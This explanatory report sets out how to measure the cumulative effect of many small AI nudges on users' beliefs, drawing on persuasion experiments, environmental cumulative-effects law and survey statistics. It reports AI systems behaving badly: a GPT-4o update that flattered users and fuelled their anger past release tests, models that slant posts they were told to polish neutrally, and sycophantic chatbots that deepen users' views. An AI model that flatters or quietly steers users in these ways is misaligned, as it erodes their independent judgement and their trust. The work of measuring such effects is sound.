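# Measuring the combined influence of many small AI nudges on what users believe

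## What is being measured, and why testing one answer at a time can miss it

A user might ask an AI assistant three or four questions a day, such as how to word a letter to her landlord, whether a diet works, or what a proposed rent cap would do to her city. After a year she has read more than a thousand answers, and a safety reviewer who checked them one at a time for dangerous instructions, abuse, or plain falsehoods would pass them all. She may still have ended the year with a view on rent caps that she would not have reached without the assistant, or with more confidence in the view she already held. Measuring cumulative influence means finding out whether such a change occurred, how large it was, and whether the answers caused it.

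Her habits are ordinary. The United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* reports that by mid-2025 more than 700 million people used ChatGPT every week and sent over 2.5 billion messages a day, or about three or four each. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) puts the number of users above one billion and lists practical guidance, writing and information-seeking as the leading uses. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start. Most of these messages have nothing to do with contested questions, so the totals give only an upper limit on the number of occasions for influence.

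Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, warn against concluding that a system is safe for sustained use because a sample of its outputs contained nothing unacceptable. They call this blind spot "trajectory neglect". In their example, a user keeps asking whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply acknowledges the user's distress and offers a plausible reading of events. Over many sessions, the assistant keeps endorsing the same account, and the user finds the alternatives harder to take seriously. They present this as a scenario to investigate and do not claim that it is common. They add that it would be hard to spot, because a gradual shift in confidence leaves no single text for a reviewer to inspect, and because a user who becomes isolated while using an assistant may have turned to it because she was already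 isolated.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company's release review failed to stop a flawed update to its GPT-4o model. OpenAI released the update on April 25, 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later because it flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. The update had gone through automated tests, hands-on checks by experts, safety evaluations and a trial with a small number of users. None of the tests required for release tracked sycophancy, and the company overrode some expert testers who felt that something was slightly off. Several changes to the model had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have tipped it into sycophancy. The case is only partly a precedent, because it involved a combination of changes to a model rather than many small nudges to users, the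 resulting behaviour was plain in single conversations once people looked for it, and nobody measured whether users' beliefs had changed.

### Nudges, beliefs and drift

For the purpose of measurement, a *belief* is a person's position on a question and their confidence in it, such as how sure they are that a rent cap would slow down building. A *value* is more general. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes values as abstract organising principles that guide a person's decisions over the long term, and points to questionnaires psychologists have built to measure them. One example of a value is how much weight someone gives to a tenant's security against an owner's freedom, which would affect their position on many questions besides rent.

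A *nudge* is one AI answer, suggestion or recommendation that could move a belief slightly, whether or not anyone intended it to. Behavioural economists use the word more narrowly, for a change in how options are laid out that steers people while leaving them free to choose. The wider sense is necessary because, according to *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), AI answers can shift people's convictions even when nobody designed them to. The paper also counts cases where a belief grew stronger or weaker without changing sides, which an evaluator who recorded only changes of side would miss.

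*Persuasion* does have an aim. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, take it to be any influence directed at changing a person's belief or behaviour, and treat manipulation as the harmful part, which works by bypassing the person's capacity to reason. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly distinguishes influence without the target's full awareness from honest argument that leaves people endorsing their new beliefs. In *overt persuasion*, an AI system openly argues for a position throughout a conversation. Most of the answers in the woman's year of use don't do this.

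Many small nudges might together produce *drift*, a gradual change in a user's beliefs, confidence or values over repeated use. The concept comes from *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift* (Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues, 2026), which describes a gradual and often unnoticed shift from a baseline towards a state the person would not typically have reached alone. In the paper's account, cognitive drift covers beliefs, confidence, what a person accepts as adequate evidence and which interpretations they still consider. Behavioural drift covers which tasks people hand over, how often they check answers and when they act on them. Someone who began by exploring political arguments with a chatbot and now passes its claims on to others without checking them has drifted in behaviour.

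Lopez-Lopez and colleagues propose a loop in which people's existing views shape the questions they ask, and the system fits its replies to them. People leave part of the thinking to the system and tend to trust what it tells them. Their questions narrow, and their confidence can rise without new information. Both accurate and false answers could have this effect. Drift can also be ordinary learning, and the researchers say explicitly that it is not harmful in itself. Their framework is conjectural and does not estimate how much anyone drifts. The "baseline" it refers to is hard for an evaluator to establish, because people's opinions change over a year with or without an assistant.

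### A lean and sycophancy move people differently

A *lean* is a consistent tilt in an AI system's output towards one side of a question, the same for all users. *Sycophancy* is a tendency to agree with or affirm the user, which pushes each user towards the view they already hold. Much of the later work depends on this distinction, and simple arithmetic shows why.

Suppose two users rate their support for a rent cap at 30 and 70 on a scale from 0 to 100. A lean that adds two points to each rating moves them to 32 and 72, which raises the average by two and leaves the distance between them unchanged. Sycophancy of equal strength pushes each user two points further toward the side they already favour, to 28 and 72. The average stays the same, but the distance grows by four. An evaluator who compares only averages will detect the lean and report that the sycophancy had no effect. If 70% of users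 start on the favourable side, sycophancy raises the average by 0.8 points, which looks like a weak lean.

Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, found that language models can change how favourable a post is towards a topic even when told to preserve its meaning. They asked nine models to improve the writing of social media posts on contested topics, then scored how favourable each text was before and after. Google's Gemma 3 shifted posts towards the "in favour" side on every topic except atheism. Models from different companies mostly shifted posts in similar directions, so a user who switches assistants may not avoid the effect. These scores measure changes in the texts and don't show whether readers' opinions changed.

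The same researchers describe the tilt with a formula that pulls every opinion toward the same point, but by different amounts. With opinions running from 0 to 1, the edited text expresses *mx* + (1 − *m*)*ν*, a weighted average of the writer's opinion *x* and a fixed point *ν* that the system treats as neutral. With *m* at 0.9 and *ν* at 0.8, an opinion of 0.3 becomes 0.35, 0.7 becomes 0.71, and 0.9 falls to 0.89. The shift is larger for opinions farther from *ν*.

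Definitions of sycophancy vary more. A popular one, which *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) traces to Sharma and colleagues, is the tendency to favor responses that match the user's beliefs over truthful ones. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) defines it as active affirmation of the user's views and reasoning, which an evaluator can apply where no true answer exists. An answer may also sound agreeable while its substance challenges what the user thinks, a combination that *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) likens to the deceptive interface designs known as dark patterns.

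All of these definitions concern what the system produces. It takes an experiment to find out whether sycophantic output pushes people further in the direction they already lean.

### What an experiment on a single answer can detect

A *randomised experiment* can show whether an assistant changes what users believe, because chance decides who gets which treatment. The groups are then alike on average in everything else, known and unknown, so a later difference too large to be due to chance must come from the treatment. Comparing heavy users with light users cannot show this, because people with strong opinions may ask more questions.

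Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, ran such an experiment with 1,500 people, each of whom made ten decisions, such as how to invest money or how much of a sum to give away. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They were then randomly assigned no chat, a chat with an ordinary AI model, or a chat with one instructed to be more sycophantic, before making their decision. The transcripts showed that the ordinary model was sycophantic, as it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the user's leaning. Yet the chats brought the choices of people with opposing leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations (*p* < 0.001).

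Researchers usually report such a result with those two numbers. The *standard deviation* (SD) measures how spread out people's answers are on a scale, and expressing an *effect size* in SD lets researchers compare studies that used different scales. If answers on a 0–100 scale have an SD of 25 points, an effect of 0.2 SD is five points and an effect of 0.01 SD is a quarter of a point. The *p*-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the treatment had no effect. By convention, researchers call a result *statistically significant* when the *p*-value is below 0.05.

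Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% wrongly expected the chats to push the camps apart. The chats drew people together, though the more sycophantic model did so less. The most likely explanation is that the chats also raised considerations people had overlooked, and that these outweighed the flattery. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, found the opposite in three experiments on four political topics with 3,285 people. The results conflict less than they seem to, because as Conlon and Schwardmann read that work, standard models had no effect on attitudes, and the shifts came from models that researchers had deliberately made more sycophantic. Either way, counting agreeable sentences in transcripts would not show how people's beliefs changed.

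Suppose an answer shifts its readers' opinions by 0.01 SD. A researcher shows it to 1,000 people, shows a neutral answer to another 1,000, and compares their opinions afterwards. Two groups of that size will typically differ by about 0.045 SD by chance (the square root of 2/1,000), and only a difference of roughly 0.09 SD or more counts as significant. The experiment will find a significant difference about 6% of the time, compared with 5% for an answer that has no effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect with this simple design, the researcher would need around 157,000 people in each group. "No significant effect" in the smaller study means that the effect is probably below a tenth of an SD, not that it is zero.

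Existing evaluations mostly look for stronger influence than small nudges. Akbulut and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested 10,101 people in three countries. Participants rated a belief from 0 to 100, held a conversation of at least five exchanges with a model instructed to advocate one side, and rated the belief again, while a control group read one-sided information cards. This is a sensible way to test for strong persuasion in a single session. Mitchell and colleagues are concerned with subtler persuasion spread across many sessions, which they consider harder to detect. Elapsed time matters as well as quantity, because ten worrying remarks that may reflect curiosity in one conversation may be a pattern if they are spread over ten weeks.

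None of this shows that small effects add up. They may fade between answers, newspapers and friends may counteract them, or people may stop noticing an argument after seeing many versions of it. Longer trials, including an eight-week trial of stealth persuasion, test directly whether the effects add up.

### Three older fields with the same problem

*Cumulative risk assessment* examines what the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) calls "the combined risks from aggregate exposures to multiple agents or stressors". A conventional assessment starts with one substance, while a cumulative assessment starts with a population and everything it is exposed to, which can include psychological and social stress as well as chemicals. EPA's *Guidelines for Cumulative Risk Assessment Planning and Problem Formulation* (2025) cover the planning stage and are not binding.

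*Mixture toxicology* is the study of how to predict the combined effect of several chemicals from their separate effects. In one experiment, eight chemicals together had a clear effect, although each was at a dose too low to have a detectable effect by itself.

The *law of cumulative environmental effects* requires officials to consider more than the single project under review. In the United States, the Council on Environmental Quality's *40 CFR 1508.7* (2016) defined a cumulative impact as the effect of an action added to other past, present and reasonably foreseeable actions, whoever undertakes them, and noted that such impacts can come from "individually minor but collectively significant actions". The Council finished removing these regulations in January 2026, with *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026), but the definition still describes the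 problem well.

One difficulty with borrowing from these fields is that a sycophantic answer changes with the reader's opinion, while a chemical has the same structure whoever swallows it.

### A running example and the order of work

The following case is invented and uses round numbers. An assistant leans slightly in favour of a cap on rents, and each user receives two answers a week that lean this way. Each answer immediately moves the user 0.01 SD towards favouring the cap. The change then fades with a *half-life* of four weeks, so 0.005 SD is left after four weeks and 0.0025 SD after eight. All users respond alike, the assistant is not sycophantic on this question, and using it does not change what else they read about rents. None of these assumptions will hold in real cases.

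An evaluator who wanted to know whether this assistant's users drift, and whether it matters, would work in this order:

1. Decide which nudges to count together, and with what baseline to compare the users.
2. Choose measures fine enough to register a small change in belief.
3. Estimate *exposure*: how many nudges on the question users receive in a given time, and how strong they are.
4. Estimate *potency*, how far one nudge of a given kind moves an average user.
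5. Predict the combined effect from exposure and potency, allowing for fading, habituation and feedback.
6. Test the prediction in people, in trials that last weeks and in systems already in use.
7. Judge whether the drift, if there is any, is harmful.

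## Deciding which nudges to count together and what to compare them with

Before choosing a measure, an evaluator has to decide which nudges to count together and what to compare the users with. Either choice can change the result even when nothing changes for the users. Environmental lawyers and risk assessors have argued about the same two choices for decades, over rivers, railways and pesticides, and some of their conclusions also apply to beliefs.

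### What American environmental law counted together

Since 1970, the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) has required US federal agencies to report on the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. An agency may still approve a harmful project after writing the report. The act does not use the term "cumulative effects", but Schultz (2012), in *History of the Cumulative Effects Analysis Requirement Under NEPA*, finds in the record of its passage that such effects were always a central concern.

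The definition of a cumulative impact quoted earlier dates from 1978 and appears in the Council on Environmental Quality's *Terminology and Index* (2010), an official print of the old rules. Its most important feature for drawing boundaries is that it includes other past, present and foreseeable actions, no matter who takes them. An agency licensing one sawmill therefore had to consider the mills already on the river and any it could expect, including those it had no say over.

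Under the same rules, an agency could not avoid a finding of significant effect by calling a project temporary or "breaking it down into small component parts". Lawyers call splitting a project this way segmentation, and the usual example is a highway submitted for review one stretch at a time. Two actions had to go into the same report if one automatically triggered the other, if one could not go ahead without the other, or if both depended on a larger plan for their justification. An assistant's memory of past chats and the model that uses it would be connected in this way, since a tilt that depends on remembering the user needs both.

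*Considering Cumulative Effects Under the National Environmental Policy Act* (1997), the Council on Environmental Quality's handbook for officials who wrote environmental impact reports, describes the main difficulty as deciding how far the analysis should extend. If analysts draw the boundaries in space and time too widely, the work becomes unwieldy, and if they draw them too narrowly, they miss important effects. The council advised drawing them around the thing affected, such as a trout fishery, and the life of the effects, instead of around the project. It noted that one mile of the San Francisco Bay delta might be subject to the decisions of more than 400 agencies. Reviewing only one agency's decisions would therefore not explain the state of that mile.

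This advice is probably the most useful part of the doctrine for an evaluator of AI. A user's belief about rent caps takes the place of the fishery, and the evaluator counts any AI output that affects that belief, for as long as the effect lasts.

### The Seven County ruling and the end of the federal rules

The 1978 definition no longer binds anyone, and the reasons matter to an evaluator, because some of them apply to AI as well.

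In May 2025 the Supreme Court decided *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a dispute over an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah. The Surface Transportation Board, which licenses railways, had produced more than 3,600 pages on the railway's effects. *Repealing Environmental Law's Magna Carta Amidst the Devolution of Environmental Law* (Lazarus, 2025) lists these effects from nearest to most remote: the track itself, the extra drilling the line would encourage, more trains and possible spills on other lines, and pollution from refineries hundreds of miles away on the Gulf Coast. An appeals court ruled that the Board had not adequately examined the drilling and refining. The Supreme Court reversed by eight votes to none, though three of the eight justices joined a separate opinion (SCOTUSblog, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v.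 Eagle County, Colorado*).

According to Kranz and Perls (2025) in *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County*, the majority held that an agency need not analyse the effects of projects separate in time or place from its own, particularly if those projects lie outside its authority or a private party would start them. Judges must largely defer to the agency on where to draw the line. The project's own effects may still count even if they occur far away, such as polluted run-off that harms fish many miles downstream.

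The case for the ruling rests on delay and control. According to the opinion as excerpted in Rieders Travis' *Administrative Law-NEPA-Deference to Administration*, the Board had approved the line in December 2021, but construction had still not begun because a court faulted a very long report for what it left out about other people's projects. The Cato Institute's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* argues more strongly that some lower courts had turned a duty to write a report into a weapon against building. As for control, the Board does not license oil wells or refineries. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three justices who concurred separately, would have decided the case on a narrow version of this point: the Board could not lawfully have refused the line because of the oil it would carry, so more information about the oil could not have changed its decision.

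Critics reply that harm can be foreseeable even when nobody in particular is responsible for it. Legal Planet's *A Critical Analysis of the Seven County Opinion* (2025) gives the example of a landlord who refuses to mend a tenant's lock and may have to pay for a burglary, although the burglar made a separate choice. Paterson (2026), in *After Cumulative Effects*, argues that agencies can now divide effects by legal authority where they once divided roads into stretches. In the review of the Keystone XL oil pipeline, burning the fuel accounted for roughly 61–79% of the oil's lifetime emissions, but the State Department, which had to approve the border crossing, had no power over drivers. Under the new test, the review could have left out those emissions, the largest effect. The Court assumed that other authorities would examine the drilling and the refining, but as Kranz and Perls point out,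 most federal environmental laws deal with one source and one pollutant at a time, so possibly nobody adds up the effects.

The Council on Environmental Quality acted separately on the regulations. It repealed its definition in 2020, restored it in 2022, and removed all its NEPA rules through an interim rule that took effect in April 2025. It made the removal final without changes on January 8, 2026, reasoning that President Trump had revoked the 1977 order that gave it the power to bind other agencies. That argument concerns the council's authority and doesn't address whether small effects add up. Policy has nevertheless moved in the same direction as the Court. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program reports that the council's September 2025 guidance instructs agencies to focus on the direct effects of a proposed action and doesn't require them to consider effects they cannot prevent,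 though they may still look further.

For an evaluator, the argument from control matters more for assigning blame than for measurement. A company cannot decide what a rival's assistant tells its users, which is a fair reason not to hold it responsible for all of the drift in their beliefs, but the full drift has still happened. The argument that measuring every influence takes too much work does apply to evaluators. Someone's opinion of rent caps depends on newspapers, neighbours and the rent itself, and an evaluator who tried to measure all of these would never finish. Sotomayor's test suggests a workable limit: an influence should be measured separately only if the result could change what somebody does, and the rest can go into the baseline.

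### Starting from the exposed person

EPA reached a similar view of boundaries through its work on public health. Its *Framework for Cumulative Risk Assessment* (2003) divides an assessment into three phases: planning, scoping and problem formulation; analysis; and interpretation of the result. Under EPA's earlier planning guidance, assessors and the managers who will use their findings should start by settling the purpose and scope. This includes considering the stressors (whatever may do harm), their sources, the people exposed, the pathways of exposure, the possible effects and the time frame.

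For the rent-cap case, a first version of that list might be as follows. The stressor is any AI answer that favours the cap. Its sources are the assistant under study and any others that people use. The people exposed are adults in a city that is debating a cap. The pathways include direct questions, summaries of news articles, and letters that the assistant drafts for a tenant. The effect is a change in support for the cap or in confidence about it, and the time frame is a year. Writing this down makes gaps easy to spot. For example, a log search for questions about rent caps would miss the drafted letters.

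EPA's *Cumulative Risk Assessment Program* describes a shift from starting with a chemical to starting with a population. Assessors then look beyond the effects of one pesticide to everything that reaches a person from food, water and the house next door. Most tests of AI systems start with the product and sample its answers. A test that starts with the person would recruit users and trace every AI answer they saw on the question. If someone asked three different assistants about the same worry, the test would include all three sets of answers. The full records would be hard to get because no single company holds them all.

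We still need a rule for deciding which exposures to add together. For pesticides, Congress supplied one. The Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 requires EPA to consider the combined risk from substances that share a *mechanism of toxicity*, meaning that they cause the same harm in the same way inside the body. Organophosphate insecticides, the standard example, all disable an enzyme that switches off signals between nerve cells, so a person who eats traces of five of them has in effect taken one larger dose. A chemical that damages the liver in some other way is left out of the sum, even if it was on the same apple. Deciding what counts as the same mechanism takes judgement. N-methyl carbamates disable the same nerve enzyme but release it much sooner, and EPA puts them in a separate group.

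This rule works poorly for AI answers if an evaluator applies it literally. A laboratory can show that two compounds attack the same enzyme, but nobody can yet show with similar confidence why a given answer changed a reader's view. It may have supplied a new fact, left out an objection, flattered her, or repeated what she had heard last week, and one answer can do all of these. Sorting the rent-cap answers by mechanism would be another form of segmentation, despite its scientific rationale, because it would split them into several small groups that might each look negligible.

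It is safer to group nudges by outcome, putting all the AI answers that bear on support for the cap into one account, whatever their route, with a plus or minus sign for direction. The signs matter here, as they seldom do for pesticides, because two answers can cancel out. Sycophancy can leave the average unchanged, so the evaluator also needs a second account that records how far each user has moved towards the side they started on.

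### One model, one provider or every assistant a person uses

In the running example, each week's nudges add 0.02 SD of support for the cap. With a half-life of four weeks, about 16% of the accumulated effect fades each week. The total therefore levels off at roughly 0.12 SD, where the amount that fades each week equals the amount added.

Suppose the two weekly answers come from different companies' assistants. Each company tests its own product properly and finds a drift of 0.06 SD. If a regulator had set a limit of 0.1 SD per product, both would pass, but the user would still have moved by 0.12 SD. The 1978 definition addressed this with its clause about counting actions regardless of who takes them, and that clause is worth keeping for AI.

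A subtler problem arises if people switch assistants. Suppose that if either of the two assistants shut down, its users would move to the other, which leans the same way. Their drift would stay at 0.12 SD, so each company could truthfully report that removing its product would change nothing. In the 2020 version of its rules, the Council on Environmental Quality (2021) excluded effects that "would occur regardless of the proposed action". Applied to each company in turn, that exclusion would count neither company as a cause of the drift, even though the drift is real. Tsirtsis and colleagues found that models from different companies mostly shift texts in similar directions, so this problem could arise in practice.

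The evaluator should therefore first estimate the total influence on a person from every assistant they use, then estimate how much each product contributes while the others stay as they are. A company that can see only its own logs can publish its figure as part of an unknown total and survey its users about which other assistants they use and how often. When the company is deciding whether to release one model, its own figure may be the right one to use, since the company can act on it directly.

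### How many questions, and for how long

Averaging over several questions can hide an assistant's influence. If an assistant moves its users 0.12 SD towards a rent cap and 0.12 SD away from road charges, the average is zero, and an evaluator who reported only that average would miss both shifts. Testing many questions separately creates false alarms instead. With 50 unrelated questions and the usual 5% significance threshold, two or three would appear to show drift even if the assistant had no influence.

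A reasonable compromise is to group questions when changing your mind about one would give you a reason to reconsider another. Rent caps, eviction rules and security of tenancy would go together, and a shift across all three could point to a change in an underlying value. The evaluator should name the groups and the expected direction in each before looking at any results, because it is too easy to find a pattern afterwards and define a group to fit it.

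The time span should depend on how long the effect lasts, as the 1997 handbook advised. In the running example, twelve weeks capture most of the drift, about 0.10 of the eventual 0.12 SD. If the half-life were a year, the drift would be about 0.22 SD after twelve weeks and would eventually reach 1.5 SD, so an evaluator who stopped at twelve weeks would mistake the early part of the curve for the whole. Until evaluators know how fast the effect fades, their choice of time span is provisional. Any fixed cut-off is also open to the objection that the government's own lawyer raised in the Seven County case, quoted by Lazarus, to rules that "woodenly excuse harms based solely on their geographic or temporal distance".

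Software updates can hide part of a model's influence, a problem that the environmental rules anticipated only in part. Suppose the company replaces its model every four weeks, each version has the same lean, and the evaluator measures each version's effect from users' opinions on its release day. The first version appears to move people by 0.06 SD, the second by 0.03 and the third by 0.015. The later versions look almost harmless, but each one maintains the shift that earlier versions caused, and opinions would slide back if the lean disappeared. Evaluators make the same mistake when they use a river's present condition as the baseline, because they leave out the damage already done. Comparing every version's users with people who never received the leaning answers avoids this error.

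### Four baselines for the same users

Environmental analysts compared each project with a *no-action alternative*, the future in which the agency did not approve it. The obvious equivalent for AI nudges, a future in which people do not use AI, is a less useful baseline because other things would still influence their opinions. Hydrologists can model a valley without the dam, but a person without an assistant would have asked a friend about rents, searched the web or left the matter alone, and each of these leads to a different opinion.

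There are at least four possible baselines, each suited to a different question. Comparing them in the running example requires two invented facts. First, people who ask a search engine the same questions also read results that lean towards the cap, and each search moves them 0.006 SD. Second, rents rose sharply that year, which moved opinion across the whole city 0.10 SD towards a cap, independently of AI.

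| Baseline | Question it answers | Drift after a year |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Do users end up somewhere they would not have reached without an assistant? | 0.12 SD |
| Neutral AI | What does the lean itself contribute? | 0.12 SD |
| Search engine | Is the assistant worse than the tool it may replace? | 0.05 SD |
| The user's earlier self | How far have users moved since they began? | 0.22 SD |

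The measured shift in the same people's beliefs after the same answers is 0.05 SD or 0.22 SD, depending on the comparison, and both figures are correct. The shift is 0.05 SD when compared with using a search engine, because the search results would have moved people by 0.07 SD anyway. It is 0.22 SD when compared with the users' own earlier beliefs, because that figure also includes the effect of the rise in rents.

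Comparing users with their earlier selves is the easiest option because it requires no second group, but without one it provides the weakest evidence that AI caused any change. It is best used to describe how much change there is to explain. The search-engine baseline is realistic for many users, but it is getting harder to construct because search engines now often put an AI-written answer above the links. A no-AI baseline needs people who agree to give up their assistants or who never had one, and the latter may differ from users in many other ways.

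A neutral assistant is the most informative baseline for a developer, because the developer can change an assistant's lean but cannot make people stop using AI. However, neutrality is hard to define. One standard is to give both sides of the rent-cap debate equal space, and another is to match the balance of expert opinion. On some questions, these standards will give very different baselines. An evaluator has to choose one, publish it, and preferably repeat the calculation with the other.

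The no-AI and neutral-AI baselines give the same figure in the table only because the example assumes that neutral answers don't change anyone's beliefs. That assumption failed in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, where both the ordinary model and the more sycophantic one brought opposing camps closer together, though the sycophantic one did so less. The sycophantic model therefore reduced disagreement compared with no chat, but left people further apart than the ordinary model did. Because the choice of baseline alone determines whether sycophancy looks helpful or harmful, a study that reports one comparison should say why it left out the other.

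The choice of comparison should depend on the decision the result will inform. A company deciding whether to correct a lean in its assistant needs a comparison with a neutral assistant, while a school deciding whether to let pupils use the assistant needs a comparison with what they would use otherwise. If nobody has specified a decision, reporting both the no-AI and neutral-AI figures requires only one extra comparison group and prevents much argument over which to use.

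### Accumulated harm in the EU's AI Act

European law already refers to AI harms that build up, though it leaves most of these choices open. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 bans two kinds of manipulation when the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The first is the use of subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The second is the exploitation of people's vulnerability because of age, disability or a particular social or economic situation. Recital 29, part of the preamble that guides how courts read the articles, refers to "harms that may be accumulated over time".

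That phrase is helpful but narrow. It appears in the recital's passage on exploiting vulnerable people, and a recital cannot create a prohibition by itself. The act doesn't specify a period over which to add up harms or a rule for combining them. Article 5 also concerns what "an AI system" does, so it offers no clear way to add together the nudges of two companies' assistants. The recital also makes allowance for distortions caused by factors outside the system and beyond the provider's control. This closely resembles the reasoning in Seven County.

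The act does not require proof that the provider intended harm, because an effect on behaviour can be enough. But the ban would almost certainly not cover the assistant in the running example. It leans slightly and uses no manipulative technique, its users can still weigh the arguments, and a shift of 0.12 SD in opinion about rents is far from significant harm. A companion app that gradually talked a lonely pensioner out of his savings would be a much stronger case. Even then, a regulator relying on the first ban would have to show that he took, in the act's words, "a decision that they would not have otherwise taken", and the article does not specify whether "otherwise" means with no app, with a neutral one, or with whatever else he would have turned to for company.

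## Choosing measures that can register a small change in belief

In the running example, a year of answers that lean towards a rent cap raises users' support for one by 0.12 SD. On a 0–100 scale with an SD of 25, that is three points. When people answer the same survey question twice in a week, their answers often differ by more than that. An evaluator therefore needs a measure with little noise, enough people to average out the noise that remains, and safeguards against other things that can shift answers by three points.

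### What to measure, and what each choice costs

The simplest measure is agreement with a statement such as "The city should cap rents". In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, 304 people rated claims on a slider from 0 to 100, before and after reading an AI answer. The slider did not allow 50, so everyone had to take a side. Such ratings are quick to collect and can register small changes, but they don't separate what a user believes from how sure she is. A user who answers 60 may be certain that she wants a mild cap, or may want a strict one but doubt that it would work.

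Asking separately about confidence helps, provided the evaluator also measures accuracy wherever a question has a right answer. On tasks with right answers, Conlon and Schwardmann found that a chat with the ordinary model made people 0.14 SD more confident and cut their errors by 0.12 SD. The more sycophantic model raised confidence further but cut errors by less, though the difference in errors was not always significant. Measuring confidence alone would have made the sycophantic model look like the better adviser. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) likewise treats confidence and the discovery of a hidden rule as separate outcomes. For rent caps, an evaluator could test accuracy by asking what share of homes the proposal covers, but not by asking whether the proposal is fair.

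Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking shifts in users' perspectives with the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's value scales, which measure broad priorities such as openness to change. A change in one of these priorities would matter more than a change of mind about rents, but it would probably also be smaller and slower. The questionnaires are long, so they suit the start and end of a long study better than a weekly survey.

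Behaviour is often what people care about most, and attitudes may predict it poorly. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models urge people to sign real petitions, which required a name and an email address. In their second study, the conversations raised signing by 19.7 percentage points and support for the petition by 0.15 SD. But across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first study, the effects on support and on signing were uncorrelated (*r* = 0.05), though with so few data points the true correlation could lie anywhere from roughly −0.5 to 0.5. In an exploratory analysis, attitudes shifted mostly among people who did not already support the cause, while signing rose mostly among those who did. A sycophantic assistant that affirms its users' views might therefore make them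 more likely to act without changing their ratings.

Instead of surveying users, an evaluator can have a model infer their views from what they write, including in old chats. Mitchell and colleagues warn that without proper validation such scores are only weak approximations tied to one context, and that a user may be in a state of mind without mentioning it. Users of AI assistants may also pick up an assistant's phrases without its opinions, or paste in text that the assistant wrote. Tsirtsis and colleagues found that models slant posts while polishing them, so a score based on polished posts would partly measure the assistant's slant.

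Users' own reports of being influenced cannot replace any of these measures. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, people regarded the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, although both kinds shifted attitudes.

For the rent-cap study, a sensible set of measures would be three or four questions on agreement, one on confidence, two on facts, and one small act that takes some effort, such as signing a letter to the council.

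### Reliability and the case for several questions

The *reliability* of a measure is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences between people. The rest is random error. Ansolabehere traces survey error to vague concepts, confusing wording and inattentive respondents in *Using Multiple Measures to Gauge and Reduce Survey Error*. According to *Measurement error when surveying issue positions*, on average 76% of the variation in answers to questions on political issues was valid and 23% was random error. On a scale with an SD of 25 points, that much random error has an SD of about 12 points, four times the drift in the running example.

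Averaging several questions helps because their errors partly cancel out while the opinion behind them stays the same. If 76 of every 100 units of variation in the answers to one question are real and 24 are error, the average of three such questions keeps the 76 units but only eight units of error, so reliability rises from 76% to 90%. This assumes that the questions measure the same opinion and that their errors are unrelated. Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder showed that voters' preferences, which political scientists had long thought incoherent, look well structured and stable when many questions on one broad issue are averaged.

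Averaging answers to several questions can hide an effect limited to one of them. If an assistant convinces people only that caps don't slow down building, answers to just one of the three questions shift, and the average shifts by a third as much. Publishing the results for each question alongside the average solves this.

*Measurement error when surveying issue positions* found that 5-point scales generally outperform 11-point ones, perhaps because people can't reliably tell a six from a seven. A 5-point scale can still reveal a small shift in a large group, because some people are always close to the line between two options. Several 5-point questions may well work better than one slider.

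### How many people a study needs

Suppose an evaluator compares two equal groups and wants an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of *d* standard deviations at the 5% significance level. The number of people needed in each group is

*n* ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.842)² / *d*² ≈ 15.7 / *d*²

A result must lie at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to count as significant, and the 0.842 is the extra margin needed for 80% of studies to reach that threshold. Because the formula squares *d*, detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people.

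Asking participants the same questions beforehand reduces the number of people a study needs. Most of the variation in later answers comes from differences that existed at the start, which the evaluator can remove using the earlier answers. If the two sets of answers have a correlation of *r*, the study needs only 1 − *r*² times as many people. With *r* = 0.8, it needs 36% as many.

| True difference | People per group, later answers only | Adjusted, *r* = 0.8 | Adjusted, *r* = 0.5 |
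|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 SD (one nudge) | 157,000 | 56,500 | 118,000 |
| 0.10 SD (twelve weeks of the running example) | 1,570 | 565 | 1,180 |
| 0.12 SD (a year of it) | 1,090 | 392 | 818 |
| 0.36 SD (nine points on the 0–100 scale) | 121 | 44 | 91 |

If nudges do accumulate, a year's drift is far easier to detect than the effect of one answer. A small study that finds no effect can't rule out a small one, and toxicology's no-observed-effect levels have the same problem.

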